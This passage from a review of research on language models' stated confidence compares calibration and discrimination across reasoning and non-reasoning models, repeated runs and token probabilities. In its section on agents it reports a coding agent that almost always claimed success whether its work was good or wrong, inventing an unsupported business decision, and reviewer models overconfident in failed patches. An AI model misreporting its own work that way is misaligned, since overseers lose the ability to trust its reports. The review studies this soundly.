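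A model's low confidence also doesn't show whether a stronger model would do better. If neither can answer the question, passing it to the stronger model costs money without improving the answer, so a good routing rule must consider both the first model's confidence and the stronger model's chance of answering correctly.

### Agents that report on their own work

An agent that edits code or operates business software may work for many steps and then report that it has finished. The person who assigned the task has to decide whether to check the work. *BrowseConf* suggests that an agent's confidence can help with this decision in web research, but the evidence from coding is much less favorable.

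In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. For each finished change, or patch, a new agent built on the same model read the code and estimated the chance that the patch was correct. They also collected estimates made before work began, and estimates from a reviewer told to look for bugs first.

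| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted after the patch | AUROC before work | AUROC after the patch | AUROC after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The reviewers were far too confident and barely better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones. All three models had a slightly better AUROC before there was a patch to look at. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. On one task, the reviewer's estimate before work began was 45%, and it noted that the main risk was finding the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing the patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance, as the 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex after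 the patch runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

Estimates made during the work were no more useful for deciding when to stop. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% when a run was a quarter done to 17% when it was three quarters done, but it fell about as much in runs that went on to succeed as in runs that failed. A system that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped some that were going to succeed.

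Prompting the reviewer to hunt for bugs first sometimes helped a great deal. In one case, a one-line patch that added a field to a list failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it 85%, but the bug hunter gave it 25% after noticing that the code that builds the output still left the field out. Across all tasks, the bug-hunting prompt reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, and raised the cost per review from $0.23 to $0.52. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence dropped by almost as much on good patches as on bad ones, and rescaling the original estimates brought ECE down to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, confidence dropped more on bad patches, as a user would want, but again the difference could be chance.

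An agent reporting at the end of its own run may not do better than these reviewers, even though they could only read files, not run tests, and had not written the patches. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in the software a company uses to manage its stock and orders. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, poor or wrong. In one case it decided, with no evidence in the system, that damaged LED boards belonged in the fridge. Mistakes in the code produced error messages, but bad business decisions usually didn't, so code that ran without errors looked like a finished job. A web research agent may be in a better position because it can check whether a page fits the clues in the question.

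Stated confidence can be used to accept some finished work automatically and send the rest for review only if it discriminates, meaning it is generally higher for correct work than for failures. Calibration matters earlier, when someone is deciding whether to give an agent the task or how many failures to plan for. As on *Humanity's Last Exam*, calibration could improve simply because newer models solve more of the tasks, without making the failures easier to find.

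### Showing the number to users

Some people take the confidence shown on screen at face value, and others use it to choose which answers to check, so it needs both calibration and discrimination.

Controlled experiments show that people respond to signs of confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated accuracy when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers even when the answers were no better. When the wording of the explanations reflected the models' internal confidence, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

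That result is encouraging for honest signals in general, but less so for verbal confidence. The people in the experiment read phrases rather than percentages, and the phrases matched internal probabilities, which closed reasoning models usually don't expose. If readers adjust their trust to the signal they see, they are likely to trust a wrong answer too much when it is marked 95%.

Even a well-calibrated number may not protect users. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gets every answer wrong and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero. They argue that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers, particularly from users who ignore low-confidence warnings.

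People are not always good judges of how well they have checked their work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants completed programming tasks with a coding agent and rated, on a five-point scale, how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. The tasks contained silent defects, and confidence was similarly high among participants who caught them and those who missed them. Participants then saw how their first solutions had performed in broader tests, but there was no evidence that their confidence was better calibrated in the second round. The study measured people's confidence in their own solutions, not their reaction to a model's score, but it is relevant to any system that relies on a person to catch errors the score doesn't flag.

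In the study, time spent and self-rated thoroughness were more informative about missed defects than stated confidence was. Participants spent substantially longer on tasks where they resolved the defect. The sixteen people who caught one defect and missed another rated their checking, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught it.

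## Does reasoning make verbal confidence more accurate?

Reasoning usually makes a model's stated confidence more accurate on problems it can work out, such as mathematics and science questions. The evidence is mixed for factual questions, where the result depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and how researchers ask for its confidence. Making a model reason for longer than it normally would has not reliably helped further.

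### Reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from Yoon and colleagues, who compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four model families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of them, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall. The other four come from the multiple-choice benchmarks SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, each split into mathematics and other subjects.

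The prompt told the model to reason its way to an answer, then assess its confidence by looking back over its thinking, and then choose one of the ten confidence bands described in the first section. Three of the reasoning models rarely carried out the second step, so the researchers inserted a sentence into their traces that started it.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model had the better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. The factual sets make the fairest comparison, because reasoning changes accuracy less there. These are the results for three of the pairs:

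| Model | Reasoning | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4-0414 | No | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1-0414 | Yes | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |
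| EXAONE-3.5-Instruct | No | 0.715 | 0.130 | 0.749 | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-Deep | Yes | 0.687 | 0.104 | 0.763 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On *Humanity's Last Exam*, calibration errors fell largely because models got more answers right. That can't explain the results on TriviaQA, where expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 0.042 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at almost the same accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B used more of the scale, but its stated confidence still rarely went below 55%.

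Discrimination improved much less for this pair. AUROC rose by only 0.013 on TriviaQA, and it varied by about 0.02 when Yoon and colleagues repeated the test on five resampled sets of questions. R1-Distill-Qwen was therefore clearly better calibrated on these questions, but its stated confidence may not have separated right answers from wrong ones any better. In the GLM pair, both calibration and discrimination improved.

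The figure of 33 out of 36 should be 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). The preprint's tables also give identical figures for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, on all six question sets. These are probably QwQ's figures, because Qwen3 Thinking got 74% of TriviaQA right in two other tests, while the tables show 77%. With Qwen3 Thinking excluded, the reasoning model did better on all three measures in 26 of 30 combinations.

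In the three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues acknowledge, the non-reasoning model had the better AUROC on multiple-choice questions. One is GLM-4's result on SuperGPQA mathematics, from the first section. GLM-4 also did better than GLM-Z1 on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.794 against 0.783), and EXAONE-3.5 did better than EXAONE-Deep on the other SuperGPQA subjects (0.567 against 0.542). Yoon and colleagues call this advantage unearned because the options reveal when a model's answer is missing. But a missing answer is real evidence of a mistake, and anyone using the model on multiple-choice questions would benefit from it. Open questions have no options to check an answer against.

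### Comparing less closely matched models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models, but on an unusual task. The preregistered study tested eleven models on six question sets. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% right. The models were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from law school admission tests, and underconfident on easy ones.

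In LifeEval, one of the six sets, a model predicts how long a person will live, given only the person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model also states the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true chance comes from official US life tables. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six. The correlation between stated and true chances was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

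The reasoning and non-reasoning groups differ in more than reasoning. The non-reasoning group includes small or old models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Haiku 3, while the reasoning group includes o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In comparisons within one company, the reasoning models also have lower ECE, with 0.031 for DeepSeek-R1 versus 0.124 for DeepSeek-V3, and 0.029 for o3 versus 0.085 for GPT-4o.

A greater difficulty is that models can calculate the confidence figure in LifeEval. A model can use rough information about how death rates rise with age to work out the chance that an 80-year-old man will die within a certain range of years, but it has no similar data for the chance that its answer about who founded the council of 500 is wrong. The result is therefore good evidence that reasoning helps models calculate probabilities, but weaker evidence that it helps them detect their own mistakes.

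### Is it the reasoning or the training?

Most of these pairs are two separate models, so the reasoning model's training could have made its stated confidence more accurate even without the reasoning. Qwen3 allows a better test because the same model can answer with its reasoning on or off. When Yoon and colleagues asked it for a verbal label without a probability range, switching reasoning on lowered its ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that GPT-5's numerical confidence and the hedging in its wording also improved when it went from no reasoning to about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question.

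Yoon and colleagues also measured confidence during the reasoning. They cut off each trace at every tenth of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model give its answer and confidence at that point. They used the factual questions, on which accuracy stays fairly stable when a trace ends early. In the reasoning models, confidence generally became more accurate as the trace went on. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no clear trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

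To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers removed them from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked the model for a new answer and confidence. One question was which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest order. In the original trace, the model suggests Denmark, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and returns to Denmark. GPT-4.1 made one version without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe", and another that kept only the lines supporting Denmark. These are the results on TriviaQA:

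| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the review of its own confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No trace | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives raised ECE to about the level without reasoning, while removing the review of confidence made little difference. Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident, but its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better. It almost always stated 95% or 65% confidence, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%.

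Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives matters most. Comparing the version without alternatives to the original trace overstates their effect, because in the published example that version has lost its hedging phrases too. It is fairer to compare it with the version that lost only the hedging. Removing the alternatives as well still raises ECE from 0.109 to 0.161 and lowers AUROC from 0.837 to 0.734. The alternatives therefore seem to help the model tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones, while the hedging mainly lowers its overall confidence to a more realistic level.

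In a final test, the researchers showed non-reasoning models three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces as examples to imitate. On TriviaQA, this cut GLM-4's ECE from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796. Qwen2.5's ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and EXAONE-3.5's from 0.118 to 0.096. No model's accuracy changed by more than two percentage points. The baseline scores came from a two-request version of the prompt, on which GLM-4 did unusually badly. With the examples, though, all three models also beat their single-request results from the main experiment.

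This test shows that a model's calibration can improve even if it isn't a reasoning model. But the three examples also demonstrate a cautious way of writing, so the test can't separate the effect of considering alternatives from the effect of copying that style. The published abstract nonetheless describes the test as "fully isolating slow thinking as the source of the calibration gains".

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), however, found that reasoning models expressed well-calibrated confidence within their reasoning text no more often than non-reasoning models, even though such expressions were among the best signs that an answer was right. Self-correction was a better sign of a right answer in reasoning models than in non-reasoning models. If these results hold for the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, the advantage of reasoning comes from how those models respond to uncertainty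 rather than from expressing it accurately more often.

### Does the confidence signal exist before the reasoning?

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, asked whether a model already has a usable estimate of its confidence or has to produce one by reasoning. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 270 questions from five sets, ranging from trivia to competition mathematics. To control the length of its reasoning, they cut the trace off at a fixed budget or, if the model finished early, added "Wait," and made it continue. This table compares no reasoning with about 220 tokens per question:

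| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | About 220 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | About 220 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

On factual questions, the reasoning hardly changed how many answers were right, but it made the model's stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Over all 270 questions, AUROC rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to as high as 0.88 with long reasoning. Average confidence stayed at about 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones. A user who took that 80% at face value would still trust far too many wrong answers. Podolak and Verma did not measure calibration error.

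Podolak and Verma then gave R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning traces to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and predicted which one R1-Distill-Qwen would choose. They treated a trace as more uncertain when GPT-4o-mini spread its probability more evenly over the candidates. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this outside estimate separated right from wrong answers almost as well as R1-Distill-Qwen's own confidence did (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that R1-Distill-Qwen has no hidden confidence estimate to report, and that its stated confidence may just summarise the alternatives in its trace.

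The outside reader had some help, because it was instructed to include both the correct answer and R1-Distill-Qwen's final answer among the candidates. These were the same when the final answer was right, so wrong answers tended to come with longer lists. The two estimates were also only moderately correlated (0.57), so they can't be the same signal.

The claim that no hidden estimate exists goes beyond the evidence. An AUROC of 0.56 shows that the confidence R1-Distill-Qwen states without reasoning is nearly useless for predicting whether its answer is correct. But the experiment didn't examine the model's internal activations, which might still contain information about correctness that the stated number doesn't reflect. Answering immediately is also unusual for a model trained to reason first. There is stronger support for the practical finding that stated confidence is least informative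 when the model doesn't reason, which is also when it takes the least compute to get.

### Questions the model can't answer from memory

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning made stated confidence more accurate on reasoning problems but could make it less accurate on difficult factual questions. They asked for confidence as a percentage and compared three kinds of models: instruct models, which are ordinary chat models; distilled models, such as R1-Distill-Qwen, which learn by imitating a stronger model's reasoning traces; and models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for reaching correct answers.

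The table gives results for AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. ECE on SimpleQA covers only the questions a model attempted.

| Model | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME ECE | AIME AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 5.3% | 0.623 | 0.615 |
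| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 7.3% | 0.702 | 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 6.8% | 0.624 | 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruct | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

Much of the improvement in AIME calibration comes from higher accuracy. A model that always stated 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.80 at Qwen2.5's accuracy and 0.24 at R1-Distill-Qwen's, which is almost exactly what R1-Distill-Qwen scored. Skywork scored 0.183, well below the 0.39 that a constant 90% would give at its accuracy. AUROC also rose for every reasoning model, which could not happen if their confidence were constant.

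On SimpleQA, R1-Distill-Qwen had a worse ECE than Qwen2.5 and about the same AUROC. Skywork, which had reinforcement learning in addition to R1-Distill-Qwen's training, only matched Qwen2.5. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, with a much lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3. On the factual questions that both models attempted, ECE fell by 18 percentage points while accuracy rose by only 7, so higher accuracy explains less than half of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1 is larger than the Qwen models and has had more reinforcement learning than R1-Distill-Qwen, so the study can't show which of these lowered its ECE.

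The smaller reasoning models also declined to answer far less often than their instruct counterparts. Across SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual set, the instruct model Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only 76 times. On the questions that Qwen2.5 declined and R1-Distill-Qwen answered, R1-Distill-Qwen was right 3.7% of the time, with an ECE of 0.717. Qwen2.5 gets no credit in an ordinary ECE for declining these questions. Reasoning doesn't seem to inevitably make models decline less, because Zeng and colleagues point out that in an earlier study OpenAI's o1 declined more factual questions than GPT-4o and was better calibrated.

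Zeng and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B seem to contradict those of Yoon and colleagues, who tested the same two models and found the reasoning model better calibrated on factual questions. The questions differed greatly in difficulty. R1-Distill-Qwen correctly answered 73% of the questions in TriviaQA and 49% in NonambigQA, but only 7% in SimpleQA.

The format of the confidence score mattered too. Yoon and colleagues ran a version of their test that asked for a plain probability instead of a band. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models then lost their ECE advantage in three of the four pairs:

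| Pair | ECE without reasoning | ECE with reasoning | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |
| GLM-4 and GLM-Z1 | 0.217 | 0.306 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 and EXAONE-Deep | 0.357 | 0.330 | 0.647 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off and on | 0.379 | 0.380 | 0.659 | 0.725 |

AUROC still improved in every pair, by 0.07 to 0.15. This suggests that reasoning helps a model rank its answers on moderately difficult facts, but the better match between stated confidence and accuracy depends partly on offering the ten bands. Zeng and colleagues also found a higher AUROC for R1-Distill-Qwen on FreshQA (0.769 against 0.732), where it got 36% right. SimpleQA, where both models knew very little, was the only benchmark with no gain in either calibration or ranking.

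### Token probabilities after reasoning

*Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) states in its subtitle that reasoning makes language models "more self-confident, especially when they are wrong". Seven non-reasoning models answered MMLU exam questions in two ways, by giving only the letter of an option or by reasoning step by step first. Reasoning raised ECE in five models, for example from 0.11 to 0.28 in Llama-3.1-8B, and lowered it slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On questions where a model chose the same option both ways, ECE rose in all seven.

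But the confidence in this study is the token probability of the chosen letter, not a stated percentage. Once a trace has settled on an answer, the model is nearly certain to write that answer, whether or not it is correct. Michael and colleagues met the same problem in a planned comparison with token probabilities, and noted that a trace that names its answer biases the probability of the final letter.

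Fu and colleagues also found that confidence rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. This may be partly because confidence in the right answers started closer to 100% and had less room to rise. The study is a good reason not to rely on token probabilities after a model has reasoned, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes verbal confidence less accurate.

### Does more reasoning keep helping?

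Zeng and colleagues found that on science questions, models were both less accurate and less confident when their reasoning traces were longer. Hard questions probably cause both long traces and low confidence, so this doesn't show what would happen if a model reasoned for longer about the same question. Testing that requires varying the trace length for one model on a fixed set of questions.

Yoon and colleagues made models continue reasoning by adding "Wait," to finished traces. This did not consistently improve calibration, and they suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

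Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between low, medium and high. They conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but it improved both accuracy and calibration on average across their five question sets. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more.

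Mei and colleagues base their conclusion partly on questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these questions, going from low to high effort raised ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because accuracy on them is zero, ECE equals the model's average confidence. The result therefore shows that o3-mini became more confident in these wrong answers, but not whether its confidence became less useful overall. If its confidence in right answers had risen by 12 points at the same time, the gap between the two would have widened. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would help settle this.

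They also had a fresh copy of the model read the first reasoning trace, look for flaws and give a new confidence score for the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. But it made Claude more overconfident, and the share of Claude's scores between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

Hiremath and Hiremath argue that a moderate amount of reasoning can be worse for calibration than either none or a lot. Their evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't a reasoning model, on 47 trick questions. One asks whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. Instead of setting a token limit, they asked for more or less reasoning in the prompt, from a direct answer to a thorough solution that tries several approaches. Mean confidence in this table is accuracy plus their reported gap:

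| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 |
| Two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 |
| Step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 |
| Several approaches, with checking | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 |

Their argument relies on expected calibration error (ECE), which they report as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the four levels. These values can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the same answers. The gaps instead show that reasoning halved the model's overconfidence. The model was almost certain of its answers at every level, but reasoning made more of them correct.

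The gap did widen between the second and third levels, but each level had only about 40 to 50 usable responses, so the drop in accuracy amounts to about four answers. The researchers could use only 42% of all responses, and they acknowledge that the model may have been more likely to give a usable reply when it was confident.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports a clearer rise in confidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to predict how confident experts were in statements from international climate reports, and its overconfidence rose from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens. This task tests how well a model estimates the experts' confidence, not how well it estimates the chance that its own answer is right. A model could overestimate climate scientists' certainty and still judge its own trivia answers well.

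### The conflict that remains

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in what they measured, but this doesn't explain the conflicting results on factual questions when one model reasons for longer. Three studies measured stated confidence and varied the amount of reasoning within a model. Podolak and Verma found that reasoning lowered R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence in its wrong answers, and Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved as reasoning traces progressed. But Mei and colleagues found that more reasoning effort raised o3-mini's confidence in its wrong answers and that calibration got worse on SimpleQA.

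This may be because Podolak and Verma, like Yoon and colleagues, started from no reasoning, whereas o3-mini already reasons at its low setting. In the first few hundred tokens, a model may consider alternatives that lower its confidence in a wrong answer, and then mostly justify the answer it has chosen. That would fit the lack of consistent improvement when Yoon and colleagues added "Wait,". It fits less well with Podolak and Verma's finding that AUROC on factual questions kept improving with longer reasoning, although AUROC wouldn't change if confidence rose equally for right and wrong answers.

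None of these studies tests this explanation directly. To do so, researchers would need to run the same model with reasoning lengths ranging from none to very long, on both easy and hard factual questions, and report its average confidence separately for right and wrong answers. They would also need to ask for confidence both in bands and as plain percentages, since changing the format alone removed most of the calibration advantage on NonambigQA.

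## Is verbal confidence better than the alternatives?

Verbal confidence is probably the best single signal for someone who has only the text from one run of a reasoning model. With a second run, combining verbal confidence with whether the two answers agree works considerably better. A hidden-state probe also usually does better than verbal confidence alone, but it requires access to the model's activations and a set of answers graded for correctness to train on.

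### One stated confidence against repeated runs

Del and colleagues made the most direct comparison with repeated runs. They tested three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks (14 MMLU-Pro subjects, GSM8K, AIME and GPQA). Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers repeatedly drew between one and eight of those runs to see how each signal improved as runs were added.

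With several runs, the final answer is the most common one, and ties are broken at random. The combined score is a weighted average of self-consistency (SC) and the average confidence stated in the runs that gave that answer (VC):

$$\text{combined} = \lambda\,\mathrm{SC} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{VC}$$

Del and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the two signals equal weight. These are the average AUROC figures:

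| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Stated confidence from a single run beat agreement between two runs in all three groups. Combining the two signals over two runs beat using either one alone over eight runs. Adding six more runs improved the result by only 0.02 outside mathematics.

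Suppose two runs of a model both answer "Cleisthenes", one at 95% confidence and the other at 85%. Agreement is 1 and average confidence is 0.90, so the combined score, which is the mean of the two, is 0.95. On another question the two runs disagree, and the answer chosen at random has 95% confidence. Agreement is 0.5, so the combined score is (0.5 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.725. Stated confidence alone would rank the second answer above the first, at 0.95 against 0.90, even though the model's two runs disagreed on the second question.

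Del and colleagues found nearly the same AUROC for almost any weight that used both signals. The reason is easy to see with two runs. If every stated confidence lies between 80% and 100%, an agreeing pair scores at least $\lambda + 0.8(1-\lambda)$ and a disagreeing pair at most $0.5\lambda + (1-\lambda)$. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.29, every agreeing pair therefore ranks above every disagreeing one, and the pairs within each group are ordered by stated confidence.

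The combined score is useful for ranking answers, but it isn't a probability. When two runs disagree, at most one is right, so an answer picked at random from such pairs is right at most half the time. A score of 0.725 for these answers is therefore too high on average. Anyone who wants a usable percentage has to rescale the scores using answers already marked right or wrong. Del and colleagues reported no calibration figures.

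### Where agreement does better

With eight runs each, agreement beat stated confidence on four of the 17 tasks:

| Task | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| Law | 0.594 | 0.668 | 0.654 |
| Physics | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.823 |
| Engineering | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.865 |

The differences in physics and engineering are tiny. AIME has only 60 problems, and its standard deviations are around 0.05. Law is the clearest exception, because agreement between two runs (0.614) was more informative than stated confidence averaged over eight. The two-run combination scored lower than eight runs of the better single signal on AIME, law and GPQA. On GPQA, the combination scored 0.803 and eight stated confidences scored 0.808.

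The starting score of 0.713 in mathematics may be too low, because the main experiment used a prompt that told the model to reflect on how certain it was. In the comparison of prompts described earlier, that wording scored about 0.04 less in mathematics than a plain request for a number. The weak prompt could therefore explain part of the rise from 0.713 to 0.842, but not most of it. The other two groups, where the prompts differed by less, also gained 0.064 each.

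These results reverse the usual finding for non-reasoning models such as GPT-3.5, where agreement was the more informative signal. One reason may be that a reasoning model already tries out and discards alternatives within a single trace, while a non-reasoning model's alternatives appear only across separate runs. Del and colleagues found some support for this by running gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort with the same token budget. Agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort than at low effort, while stated confidence remained strong.

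All three models are mid-sized and open, so the figures may differ for the strongest closed models. The method is easy to apply to those models too, because it needs only the text of two replies.

### Token probability depends on where it is read

The token probability of an answer changes with the text before it, which complicates comparisons with verbal confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured how much this affects the comparison. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for a best guess and the probability that it was correct, using four question sets, for 20 combinations of model and question set. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability.

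Their token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's $T$ tokens, which stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

In one version, the answer followed the bare question. In another, it followed the full prompt that had originally produced it, including the request for a probability. The averages over the 20 combinations were:

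| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

By AUROC, stated confidence is clearly better than token probability in one version and worse in the other, for exactly the same answers.

Token probability had almost the same average ECE with both texts, but its ECE in individual combinations changed a lot, in both directions. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, so it was mostly too low in the first case and too high in the second. Which of the two was closer depended on the model's accuracy. Across the 20 combinations, the ECE difference between stated confidence and token probability averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the text moved it by 0.287. The better signal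 switched in eight of the 20, counting only cases where the confidence intervals showed a clear winner with both texts.

Most of the effect came from the instructions. Given only the question, a chat model might normally begin with a full sentence, so a bare name would be an unlikely start. When Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a short answer, the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence fell from 0.153 to −0.019. If a system is scoring its own answers, it makes sense to measure token probability under the prompt that produced them. By that standard, token probability ranked these models' answers better than their stated confidence did.

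None of these models reasoned before answering. Four were ordinary instruction-tuned models, and Qwen3.5-9B had its reasoning switched off. Kim and Kang found a similar shift in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but left reasoning models for future work.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang et al., 2026) reports figures for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B-Reasoning. On TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.825 for Qwen and 0.669 for Ministral, while the average probability of the answer's tokens had AUROCs of 0.636 and 0.569. Token probability also had the higher ECE in both models. One would expect this when a finished reasoning trace has already settled the answer, and it fits Kumaran's results for reasoning models.

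### What happens when the model rates a supplied answer

Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence on answers the models had not written. They put an answer where the model's guess would go, without saying where it came from, and let the model write only the probability.

- The dataset's standard form of a correct answer received 11.4 percentage points more confidence than another accepted form of the same answer.
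- A correct answer received only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one, taken from another model's mistakes on the same question. In 22% of pairs the wrong answer received more, and in 46% the two received the same.
- On questions a model had got wrong, its own wrong answer received 4.4 points more than another model's wrong answer.
- An answer to a completely different question received 18% on average, so the models did notice obvious nonsense.

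Changing the spelling of a correct answer moved confidence about twice as much as replacing it with a plausible mistake. A team that uses one model to check another's answers would get little help from these confidence ratings, and a threshold chosen on the checking model's own answers wouldn't suit the other model's. The result is weaker evidence about reasoning models, which could work through the question before giving a rating.

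### Measures taken over the whole trace

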